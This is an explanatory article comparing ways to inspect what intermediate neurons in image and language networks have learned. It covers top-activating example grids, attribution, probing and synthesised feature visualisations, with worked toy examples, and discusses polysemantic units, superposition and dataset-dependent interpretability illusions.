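# Visualising what intermediate neurons learned, compared with attribution and probing

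## Intermediate neurons and three ways to inspect them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "Labrador retriever", through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the results and passes them on. The layers between input and output, called hidden or intermediate layers, hold most of what the network has learned. These layers contain only unlabelled numbers, so a person can learn almost nothing by reading them directly.

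Researchers use three families of methods to try to interpret those numbers. Visualisation makes pictures of whatever activates a given part of the network. Attribution traces an output back to the pixels or hidden units that contributed to it. Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a named property, such as "striped", from a layer's activations. These methods address different questions, and much of the trouble with them comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

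### A layer as a cube of numbers

The smallest part that people usually inspect is the unit, or neuron, which outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. Most layers in an image network are convolutional, so they run the same detectors at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents the output of such a layer as a cube. Two dimensions give the horizontal and vertical position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or detector. Each cell holds the activation of one detector at one position.

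Slicing the cube at one channel gives a map of where in the image one detector responded, while slicing it at one position gives the activation vector, the list of every detector's response at that spot. Because a channel uses the same detector everywhere, researchers mostly treat the whole channel as one unit, and many papers call it a "neuron" too.

Most of the work on visualising hidden layers used a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, where it won the classification task, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with trainable weights. Most of these are inside nine larger blocks, which later researchers also call layers and name mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b.

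At mixed4c, in the middle of the network, the cube has 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, so one photograph produces 196 activation vectors and 100,352 activations. Deeper layers have fewer positions and more channels, going from 28 by 28 positions and 256 channels at mixed3a to 7 by 7 and 1,024 at mixed5b. The nine blocks have 5,488 channels in total. Early channels respond to edges and textures, and later ones to things like dog snouts. Several later channels respond to floppy ears, with slight differences in the length and droop they respond to most. This makes sense because the network has to tell apart about a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

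*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the paper could not yet explain why. If they are, the famous pictures from GoogLeNet make neurons in general look more meaningful than they are. But that impression of GoogLeNet may be wrong. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* reports a count by Bau, Zhou and colleagues of how many distinct human concepts had a matching unit in each of four network designs, and GoogLeNet came third. Wider layers do better on this count, though, so it doesn't settle which network has the cleaner units.

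### Why a single unit can mislead

Researchers can sometimes interpret a layer one unit at a time, identifying one unit as a snout detector and another as a wheel detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1 and concluded in *Zoom In* that the typical unit is understandable, though not always at first sight.

Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, but the synthesised pictures show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side, with no visible feature in common. A unit that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, and you can't tell from its activation alone which of them is in the image. Connections between such units are even harder to interpret,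 because a link between two units with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations.

The usual explanation treats the 512 activations at one position of mixed4c as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and it works as a detector whose output is the weighted sum of the activations. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and got a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, may therefore lie along a direction that matches no single unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares units to letters of the alphabet, which can spell everything in English but reveal far less than words do about what English can express.

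Superposition is a hypothesis about why training produces polysemantic units. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in mixed4c, built from wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, they found the car feature spread over a number of units that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves room. A space with *n* axes has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. So a layer can store more features than it has units, with some interference between them. The interference causes little trouble when the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs.

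Single units still seem easier to interpret than random directions, though the evidence is mixed. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions looked as meaningful as units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later replaced the 256 channels of one layer with 256 mixtures of them, without changing the network's performance, and found that fewer of the mixtures than of the original channels matched a human concept. *Feature Visualization* mostly supports the later result, reporting that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than units do. Single units are therefore a decent place to start looking. Some features lie along other directions, but as the same article acknowledges, nobody in 2017 had a good way to pick better ones.

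One later answer is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It approximates the activation vector *x* by *b* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*, where *b* is a constant vector, each *dᵢ* is a direction in the dictionary, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is the amount of that direction in *x*, which is zero for most *i*.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers. InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of units that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations have no unit. The autoencoder found directions that respond to curves at some of these missing orientations, so the network did represent those curves, though not in dedicated units. Gorton also examined unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations.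 The autoencoder split it into one detector for each orientation and a leftover detector for both, which shrank when Gorton increased the pressure to use few directions. Gorton makes clear that these are chosen examples, not a survey of the network. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, later applied a variant of the method to layers mixed4a to mixed4e.

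*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) provides broader evidence from 560 participants. The study took 80 units from ResNet-50, another image classifier, and for each unit found a direction that accounted for much of what activated it. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong group. They did better with directions than with units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Setting a direction to zero also generally lowered the network's class score more than setting a unit to zero, so the network's classifications depended more on the directions. The paper is right to interpret the human result cautiously, because the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which is only a loose proxy for understanding.

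Language models have the same problem. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models and a basic obstacle to interpreting neurons one at a time.

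### What each method asks

Visualisation shows what activates a unit, using either real images from a dataset or images that an optimiser creates by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. The same method applies to a direction or a whole activation vector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that these pictures don't show how the network combines the things it detects into a decision.

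Attribution estimates what contributed to a particular output. Given one input and one output, such as a photograph and its "dog" score, it assigns a score to every pixel, position or unit. Pixel scores drawn over the photograph as a heat map form a saliency map. The map shows where the important pixels are, but a viewer still has to guess what about them mattered, such as the ear itself or the texture of its fur.

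Probing starts with a factor named in advance. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) ask whether a given part of the model contains information about such a factor. They test this with small classifiers called probes, which they compare to thermometers placed at many points in the network without disturbing it. The raw pixels already contain all the information a network could extract from a photograph, and later layers can only lose some of it. But a layer can arrange the information so that a very simple classifier can use it, and this is what a simple probe measures.

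| | Visualisation | Attribution | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What activates this unit? | What contributed to this output? | Can a simple classifier read this named property from the layer? |
| **Input** | The network and a chosen unit or direction, plus a dataset if the pictures are real images | The network, one input and one chosen output | A layer's activations for many examples |
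| **Output** | Pictures | A score for each pixel, position or unit | A small classifier and its accuracy |
| **Extra labels** | None | None | A label for the property on every example |
| **Usual scope** | The whole model: one unit across all inputs | One input | The whole model: one layer across a dataset |

The difference in the labels row matters most in practice. Someone who wants to probe for "grass" must first think of grass, then find or make a set of images with grass labelled, whereas visualisation can reveal things that nobody thought to name.

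The three approaches overlap. An activation grid is a form of visualisation, but it covers a single input, showing a synthesised picture for each position in one photograph. Researchers can also average attribution scores over thousands of inputs. Network Dissection, the method behind Bau, Zhou and colleagues' count, examines single units, as visualisation does, but needs labels, as probing does. It uses some 60,000 images, most with the concepts marked pixel by pixel.

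### From 2009 to 2017

Before 2009, researchers could easily display the first layer of an image network, whose weights can be shown as small pictures, but had few ways of looking deeper. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit. They called this activation maximisation and tried it on small networks for handwritten digits and patches of natural images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to ImageNet classifiers to produce a picture of a class that was not tied to any particular image. They also introduced the saliency map, an attribution method for a single photograph that uses the same gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Probing developed somewhat separately, largely in research on language;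 Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies of word representations in 2015, with Alain and Bengio bringing the idea to vision a year later. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described feature visualisation and attribution as the field's two main threads, while noting that some papers had used the name "feature visualization" for attribution. Activation maximisation predates the saliency map by four years, but *Local vs distributed representations* puts attribution first, as a way to find *where* the important pixels are, and visualisation later, as a way to explain *what* they show. That order fits the shift of attention in the 2010s.

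### A toy layer

Suppose a layer has three units. Unit 1 detects dog snouts and feeds the "dog" output with weight 2. Unit 2 detects green backgrounds and has output weight 0, so it cannot change the answer. Unit 3 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, like unit 55 of mixed4e. Real networks are this simple only near the end. In InceptionV1, the class scores are a weighted sum of the activations at mixed5b, but their relation to the activations at earlier layers is more complicated.

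A photograph of a dog on a lawn might give the activation vector (3, 5, 0). The "dog" score is then 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6. Unit 3 adds nothing, whatever its weight, because its activation is zero.

Visualising unit 2, the most active of the three, produces pictures of lawns and foliage. These accurately show what the unit detects, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that grass helps the network classify this image as a dog. Attribution avoids that mistake by assigning 6 to unit 1 and 0 to unit 2, but without pictures it doesn't show what either unit detects. A probe for "grass" would succeed on this layer because unit 2 carries that information. But as Belinkov warns, the probe and the network learn separately, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the property. Even a probe for "dog" could rely on unit 2 if most of the dogs in its training photographs were standing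 on grass.

An activation of 4 in unit 3 could mean a cat or a car. If a collection has many cats and few cars, the nine photographs that activate the unit most may well all show cats, and someone looking at them may label the unit a "cat detector".

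## Build a grid of the real inputs that activate each unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many real inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. This requires a dataset and enough computing power to process it, but no labels or optimisation. The main difficulties are deciding what to show and not reading too much into it.

### From activations to pictures

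The first step is to choose a layer and a dataset. For image classifiers, a common dataset is the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 photographs, which *Complete or Sparse* (2026) ran through four networks. A program then passes every image through the network and records the layer's activations. It reduces each channel's map to one score per image, usually the maximum or the mean, and ranks the images separately for each channel. Finally, it keeps the top nine or twenty, crops each photograph around the position that responded most, and lays out the crops in a grid.

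Storage can be a problem. InceptionV1's layer mixed4c produces 100,352 activations per image, so a full record for 50,000 images comes to about 5 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only the maximum of each channel takes 512 numbers per image, or about 100 megabytes in total. The position of each maximum is worth saving too, because otherwise the program has to run the network again to find where to crop. If only the maxima are saved, switching to the mean later also requires running the network again.

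One step across this layer's 14 by 14 map corresponds to 16 pixels of a 224-pixel photograph, but each activation depends on a much wider region, called its receptive field. A 16 by 16 pixel crop would therefore leave out most of what influenced the activation.

Some methods skip the reduction. *DUNE* (2026), which splits polysemantic units into their separate meanings, ranks individual positions (or tokens, in a transformer) instead of images. With 50,000 images, each channel at this layer would have 9.8 million candidates. One photograph of a brick wall could then fill a whole grid with nearly identical crops, which can't happen when each image gets a single score.

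### Choices that change the grid

The maximum suits units that detect objects or parts, while the mean suits units that detect textures and backgrounds covering a scene. For example, a small snout in one photograph might drive a channel to 10 at one position and leave it at 0 at the other 195, while a second photograph produces an activation of 1 everywhere. The maximum ranks the first photograph higher, 10 to 1, but the mean ranks the second higher, 1 to about 0.05. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) chose the maximum to summarise InceptionV1, reasoning that a mean could dampen important channels.

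The maximum also has a weakness, because a single odd position can decide the ranking. Hohman and colleagues found five channels in mixed3a and mixed3b that fired strongly whatever the image showed. One, channel 67 of mixed3a, responded to the frame of the image. The researchers excluded all five channels and recomputed their results.

Crops would quickly expose a frame detector, because they would all come from the edges of photographs, whereas a grid of whole images would look like a random assortment. But a tight crop can remove the surroundings a viewer needs to recognise an object, so a heat map over the whole image is a reasonable compromise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 generated images, lays out the top 20 for a neuron with their heat maps, and asks a vision-language model whether the neuron responds to one visual feature or several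 unrelated ones.

Top examples also show only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour. Real images can cover the whole range of activations, which *Feature Visualization* describes as a big advantage. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used that range as one check on whether GoogLeNet's units had consistent meanings. A simple way to show the range is to divide it into bands and display a few images from each. If the top band contains only dogs and the next contains dogs, rugs and teddy bears, "dog detector" is probably the wrong name for the unit.

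Sampling inputs completely at random is wasteful when most of them barely activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study in which people rated written descriptions of neurons, instead used importance sampling, which draws the more informative inputs more often and corrects for this with weights. This cut the labelling cost about 30-fold. Together with a better way of combining the ratings, it reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

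It can also help to include the inputs that activate a unit *least*. *What is Missing?* (2026) is about neurons activated by the absence of a concept. The top examples for such a neuron may have nothing visible in common, while the lowest-ranked examples contain the concept. In networks like InceptionV1, though, a ReLU step replaces every negative activation with zero, so many images may tie for last place. A useful ranking needs the values from before that step.

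### A matrix of units and classes

Another common grid uses colours instead of pictures. Each row is a class or other group of inputs, each column is a unit, and each cell's colour shows the unit's average activation for that group. A viewer can compare hundreds of units at once, but still has to look at example inputs to learn what any of them detects.

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ActiVis*, describe a tool of this kind they built at Facebook. They started in April 2016 and held design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some liked to follow individual examples they knew well, and others preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics. The first version showed the activations for only one example at a time, so users couldn't compare examples. The second put examples and groups side by side, but it was overwhelming because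 it drew a block for every operation in the model, sometimes nearly a hundred. After twelve months they had settled on a diagram of the model from which the user picks a layer, with a matrix for that layer alone.

A row in this matrix can be a single example, a class, or a user-defined group, such as every question containing the word "where". Sorting the columns by their average for one class puts the units that class activates most strongly next to each other, which makes it easier to see which other rows share them. If *S* is a table of examples by groups, with a 1 wherever an example belongs to a group, and *A* is a table of activations, with examples as rows and units as columns, then *S*ᵀ*A* gives the total activation of every unit for every group. Dividing each row by the size of its group gives the averages. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of examples, and Kahng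 and colleagues tested the tool on a dataset with 5 million of them.

A unit's average activation over a group doesn't show how its activations vary. A unit that outputs 10 for a tenth of the group and 0 for the rest has the same average as a unit that outputs 1 every time. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than the average, so the team tried adding each unit's variance and distribution. Others objected that these could mislead too, because they miss patterns across many units. The team then added a two-dimensional map that places examples with similar activations close together. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) also avoid averaging, by recording which combinations of units are on and off for each class. They tried this on handwritten digits and left scaling it to many neurons for later.

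Three Facebook employees then tried ActiVis on their own text models for an hour each. Two valued being able to add their own test sentences, such as "Let's take a cab", which a model should recognise as a request for transport. One of these two also noticed that some words activated a layer strongly, while others he had expected to matter did not. The third found that sentences with very different content produced similar activations and that some units never activated, so he or she decided to change the training settings. The participants got ideas from the matrix about what to try next, but it is less clear whether the ideas were good, since Kahng and colleagues left the effect on model training to a later study. The paper also describes an analyst whose ranking models improve after she notices idle units, but this is an illustrative scenario, not an observed session.

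Summit counts how many images of a class have a given channel among their most active, rather than averaging activations, so a few extreme images can't dominate. Comparing these counts between classes shows how a layer groups them. The class "horsecart" is closest to machines such as harvesters and snowploughs in the early layers, to animals such as bison and oxen in the middle, and to machines again at the end. Summit also estimates how strongly each channel feeds the channels in the next layer, and draws the main channels and connections for a class as a graph. Hovering over a channel shows the ten image patches that activate it most.

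The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, contained detectors for fingers, hands and people, and no detector for fish or scales until mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photographs show a person holding the fish. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because it has venomous spines. Its graph had no people detectors. They conclude that the network uses people to represent the tench class. The finding about the photographs is solid, and the graph prompted it. But the hand detectors could be active without affecting the answer, like the grass unit in the toy layer. Their connections to later channels make an effect more plausible, but a proper test would remove the hands from the images, or switch off the channels that detect them, and see whether the tench score fell.

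### Missing images and shared context

A grid can show only what is in the dataset. If a unit responds to handwriting, a collection of wildlife photographs has no good examples of what activates it, but the grid will still show the nine photographs that activate it most, and a viewer may well find something they have in common. *DUNE* says that the choice of dataset defines which concepts the method can extract. Even with a broad dataset, strongly activating images may not summarise the unit coherently, according to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). Larger displays are also limited by their dataset, including the activation atlases that Google researchers built from a million ImageNet photographs.

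Even with suitable images, it may be unclear which part of them activates the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists this difficulty alongside missing images and the resources the search requires. *Feature Visualization* gives examples from mixed4a. The top images for unit 6 suggest baseballs, but the unit may be responding to stripes. Those for unit 240 suggest animal faces, but a snout may be enough to activate it. Cropping helps only a little, since any crop that contains the ball's stitching also contains some of the ball.

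An odd example can help show what a unit responds to. A synthesised picture for unit 143 of the same layer suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but the real images that activated it included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The spoon is good evidence that the unit responds mostly to the texture, though it could easily have been dismissed as noise.

### One neuron, three meanings

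Changing the dataset can completely change what a unit appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model from 2018. The sources were questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768 activations at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence.

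Among the Quora questions, the ones that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have reached a confident but probably wrong conclusion about what the neuron detects.

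To measure how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list held top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 for random directions (82%), and 4 of 29 for random sentences (14%). On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The samples are small, and some annotators found patterns far more readily than others. But if random directions show patterns about as often as neurons do, a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is special.

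Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to annotators seeing patterns that weren't there, but mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could use the activations to tell the sources apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. A small group of outlying sentences appeared in many lists, but the illusion remained after the researchers removed them.

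They also found some directions with a more stable meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs within any single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources. That is still far more than expected by chance, so some meanings carry over from one kind of text to another.

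The study recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. A separate grid for each dataset prevents one dataset's examples from displacing another's. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets. In the other 62%, a single ranking of both datasets would have taken its top ten from one of them and hidden the other's pattern.

Later work has partly adopted the advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top prompts from a mixture of many text collections, and each set of prompts drew on at least two collections. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes testing on several datasets as part of a minimum standard for claims about small sets of neurons. It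 re-examined neurons said to detect when a language model is making things up. The detection replicated on three sets of questions, but other neurons could have served as well.

The problem with random directions extends beyond BERT. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for trained models in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Autoencoders with some parameters frozen at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 on such a test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

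Image units may be less prone to this, since the channels that Bau, Zhou and colleagues studied matched human concepts more often than random mixtures of those channels did. Checking is still easy. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks, and the same idea works for a grid. A researcher can make extra grids from random directions or an untrained copy of the network, shuffle them in with the real ones, and see whether viewers can tell the difference.

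## Synthesise an image of what a unit responds to

Top examples can only come from existing images. Activation maximisation instead makes a new image by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly. The basic procedure is simple, and most research on it since 2009 has focused on making the images recognisable to people.

### Climbing the gradient

The program starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the network to get the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It changes every pixel a little, in proportion to its gradient, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, the aim is to maximise *a*(*x*) over all possible images, and each step applies the update

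*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε* ∂*a*/∂*x*ₜ

where *ε* is the step size. Training a network also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a unit computes *a* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. The unit responds most to a bright left pixel beside a dark right one, so it detects an edge. Its gradient is (2, −1). Starting from (0.5, 0.4), where the activation is 0.6, and using a step size of 0.1:

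- Step 1 gives (0.5 + 0.2, 0.4 − 0.1) = (0.7, 0.3), with an activation of 1.1.
- Step 2 gives (0.9, 0.2), with an activation of 1.6.

A third step would make the left pixel brighter than white, so real programs limit or penalise extreme values. In a real network the gradient also changes as the image changes, so the program recomputes it at every step. The search finds a nearby maximum of the unit's activation, which may not be the highest one.

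### Why the plain method gives noise

On a real network, this procedure usually produces something like television static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image made for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, although it looks like noise to a person.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the optimiser can change each one separately. Many tiny changes can add up to a large activation without forming any visible shape. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, exploit much the same sensitivity. The network's structure also contributes to the noise, because layers that shrink the map by skipping or pooling positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* considers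 this an important part of the cause, but acknowledges that nobody fully understands the noise.

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning brightness that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The program maximises *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R* might be the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. But real edges are high-frequency too. In the two-pixel example, *R* is *x*₁ − *x*₂ while the left pixel is brighter, and setting *λ* to 1.5 changes the gradient from (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5). Both pixels now brighten equally, so the edge in the edge detector's picture never gets stronger.

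Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image by a small random amount before each step. Even these small changes help a lot, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the unit when it moves. A snout still activates the unit after shifting by three pixels.

A third approach has the optimiser adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad shifts in brightness to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that broad ones change more readily, and changing a broad wave alters many pixels together. Unlike a penalty, this leaves the peaks of the activation where they were and only affects which peak the search reaches. The article's full procedure runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes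 it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

These techniques are still used, now often to visualise sparse autoencoder features. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with random transformations, and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises waves.

The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second network trained to produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator *G* that turns a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into an image. The program then searches for the code that maximises *a*(*G*(*h*)), so it can only reach images that the generator can produce. *DEXTER* (2025) instead optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, until the resulting image activates the chosen units.

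### The cost of a stronger prior

All these remedies act as priors, or assumptions about what images normally look like. Nguyen and colleagues put them into one update with three terms:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε*₁ ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*ₜ) + *ε*₂ ∇log *p*(*x*ₜ) + noise

The *ε*₁ term moves the image towards whatever activates the target *y*, the *ε*₂ term moves it towards realistic images, and the noise adds variety. Setting *ε*₂ and the noise to zero gives the plain method, which produces static. Raising *ε*₂ makes the image clearer, but more of the image comes from the prior and less from the unit.

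How much this matters depends on the prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, then visualised it with a generator trained on ordinary photographs. The images had the swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed its own. Text prompts seem more restrictive. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compared methods on an autoencoder feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes. The best image from DEXTER, which uses text prompts, reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, and the paper proposes a competing method, but it is plausible that DEXTER did worse because a prompt can only specify what words can describe.

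A weak prior also has a drawback, because the optimiser can push a unit far beyond its usual range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity, and these raised the predicted response of a face-selective region about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. They describe such images as super-stimuli rather than typical examples. A network may also process them differently from photographs.

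### Choosing a target

The same procedure works for anything with a gradient, so the target needs choosing as carefully as the prior.

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activation over all positions |
| Direction | A weighted sum of several channels |
| Whole layer | The sum of all squared activations, as in the DeepDream images of 2015 |
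| Class output | The class's score, or its probability |

Maximising a class's score can produce quite a different image from maximising its probability. The network computes probabilities by comparing scores. With two classes, raising "dog" from 5 to 7 has the same effect on its probability as lowering "cat" from 3 to 1. Maximising the probability of "dog" may therefore remove evidence of cats instead of adding a dog. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from maximising scores.

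Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" score will probably also activate "impala", since the two antelopes look alike, and so may not show what distinguishes either. They recommend optimising the logarithm of the probability instead, which worked well with a strong learned prior. *Feature Visualization* also says that a strong prior makes probabilities usable, so the two recommendations are compatible.

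For hidden layers, the choice between units and directions may matter more than the choice of prior. *A Distributional View* used one method to make four pictures for each of 100 random neurons and 100 random autoencoder features in DINOv3, a vision model. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features met the success threshold of 2.5. The gap is large, though this was a small pilot with a language model as the only judge.

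### Finding more than one meaning

Each search produces one picture, and Nguyen and colleagues note that searches started from different random noise often produce similar pictures. This is a serious problem for polysemantic units. *Feature Visualization* addresses it by optimising several images at once and adding a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

The method compares images by their Gram matrices. Entry *G*ᵢⱼ of an image's matrix is the product of the activations of channels *i* and *j*, summed over all positions, so the matrix records which channels respond together but not where. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' matrices, summed over all pairs of images. Cosine similarity is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and falls as their proportions diverge.

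With this term, the images synthesised for unit 55 of mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. The term also helped to interpret unit 143 of mixed4a, which had seemed to detect dogs' heads but responded to a spoon. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving the other way, which also suggested that the unit responds to texture.

In the toy layer, unit 3 responds to cat faces and car fronts. Suppose the best cat image activates it to 10 and the best car image to 9. A single search may well stop at the cat. Now suppose the program optimises two images together and subtracts *λ* times their similarity:

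| Pair of images | Total activation | Similarity | Score with *λ* = 2 | Score with *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cat twice | 20 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 15 |
| Two different cats | 20 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 17 |
| A cat and a car | 19 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 18 |

With *λ* = 5 the best pair shows a cat and a car, but with *λ* = 2 it shows two different cats. Raising *λ* indefinitely doesn't solve this, because *Feature Visualization* found that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. A pair of different cats is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects only cats.

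Another option is to separate a channel's meanings before visualising them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits a polysemantic channel into several channels that each respond to one concept. A separate search can then synthesise an image for each new channel.

### What synthesis can separate

The main argument for synthesis is that it can distinguish what activates a unit from what merely appears in the same images. Suppose every photograph that strongly activates the snout detector, unit 1, shows a dog on a lawn. The photographs alone can't show whether unit 1 responds to the snout or the grass. But changing the grass doesn't affect unit 1, so the gradient at those pixels is zero and nothing pushes the optimiser to draw grass.

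Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images to make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Real photographs that produce this caption would presumably include plenty of birds, so people looking at them would have no reason to suspect that the network was responding to the branches. The edited photograph is stronger evidence that it was, but the researchers got the idea for that test from the synthesised images.

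Synthesis can also reveal what varied top examples have in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised autoencoder features inside Stable Diffusion. For one feature, they got coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The feature's top examples shared no object or texture, but they shared a diagonal composition that was hard to notice from the examples alone. The method needed a good starting image, made by amplifying the feature while Stable Diffusion generated a picture. Without one, every search ended in noise. Some of the final pictures' content may therefore come from the starting image.

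The argument is weaker for methods with a strong prior. A generator trained on photographs of dogs on lawns may draw the lawn along with the dog, which brings back the correlation that synthesis was supposed to remove.

### Three newer methods

By 2023, the 2017 recipe was failing on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The paper's method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). It fixes the magnitudes at their ImageNet averages and optimises only the phases, which halves the number of values to optimise and prevents excess high-frequency energy. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the pictures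 can still show recognisable things.

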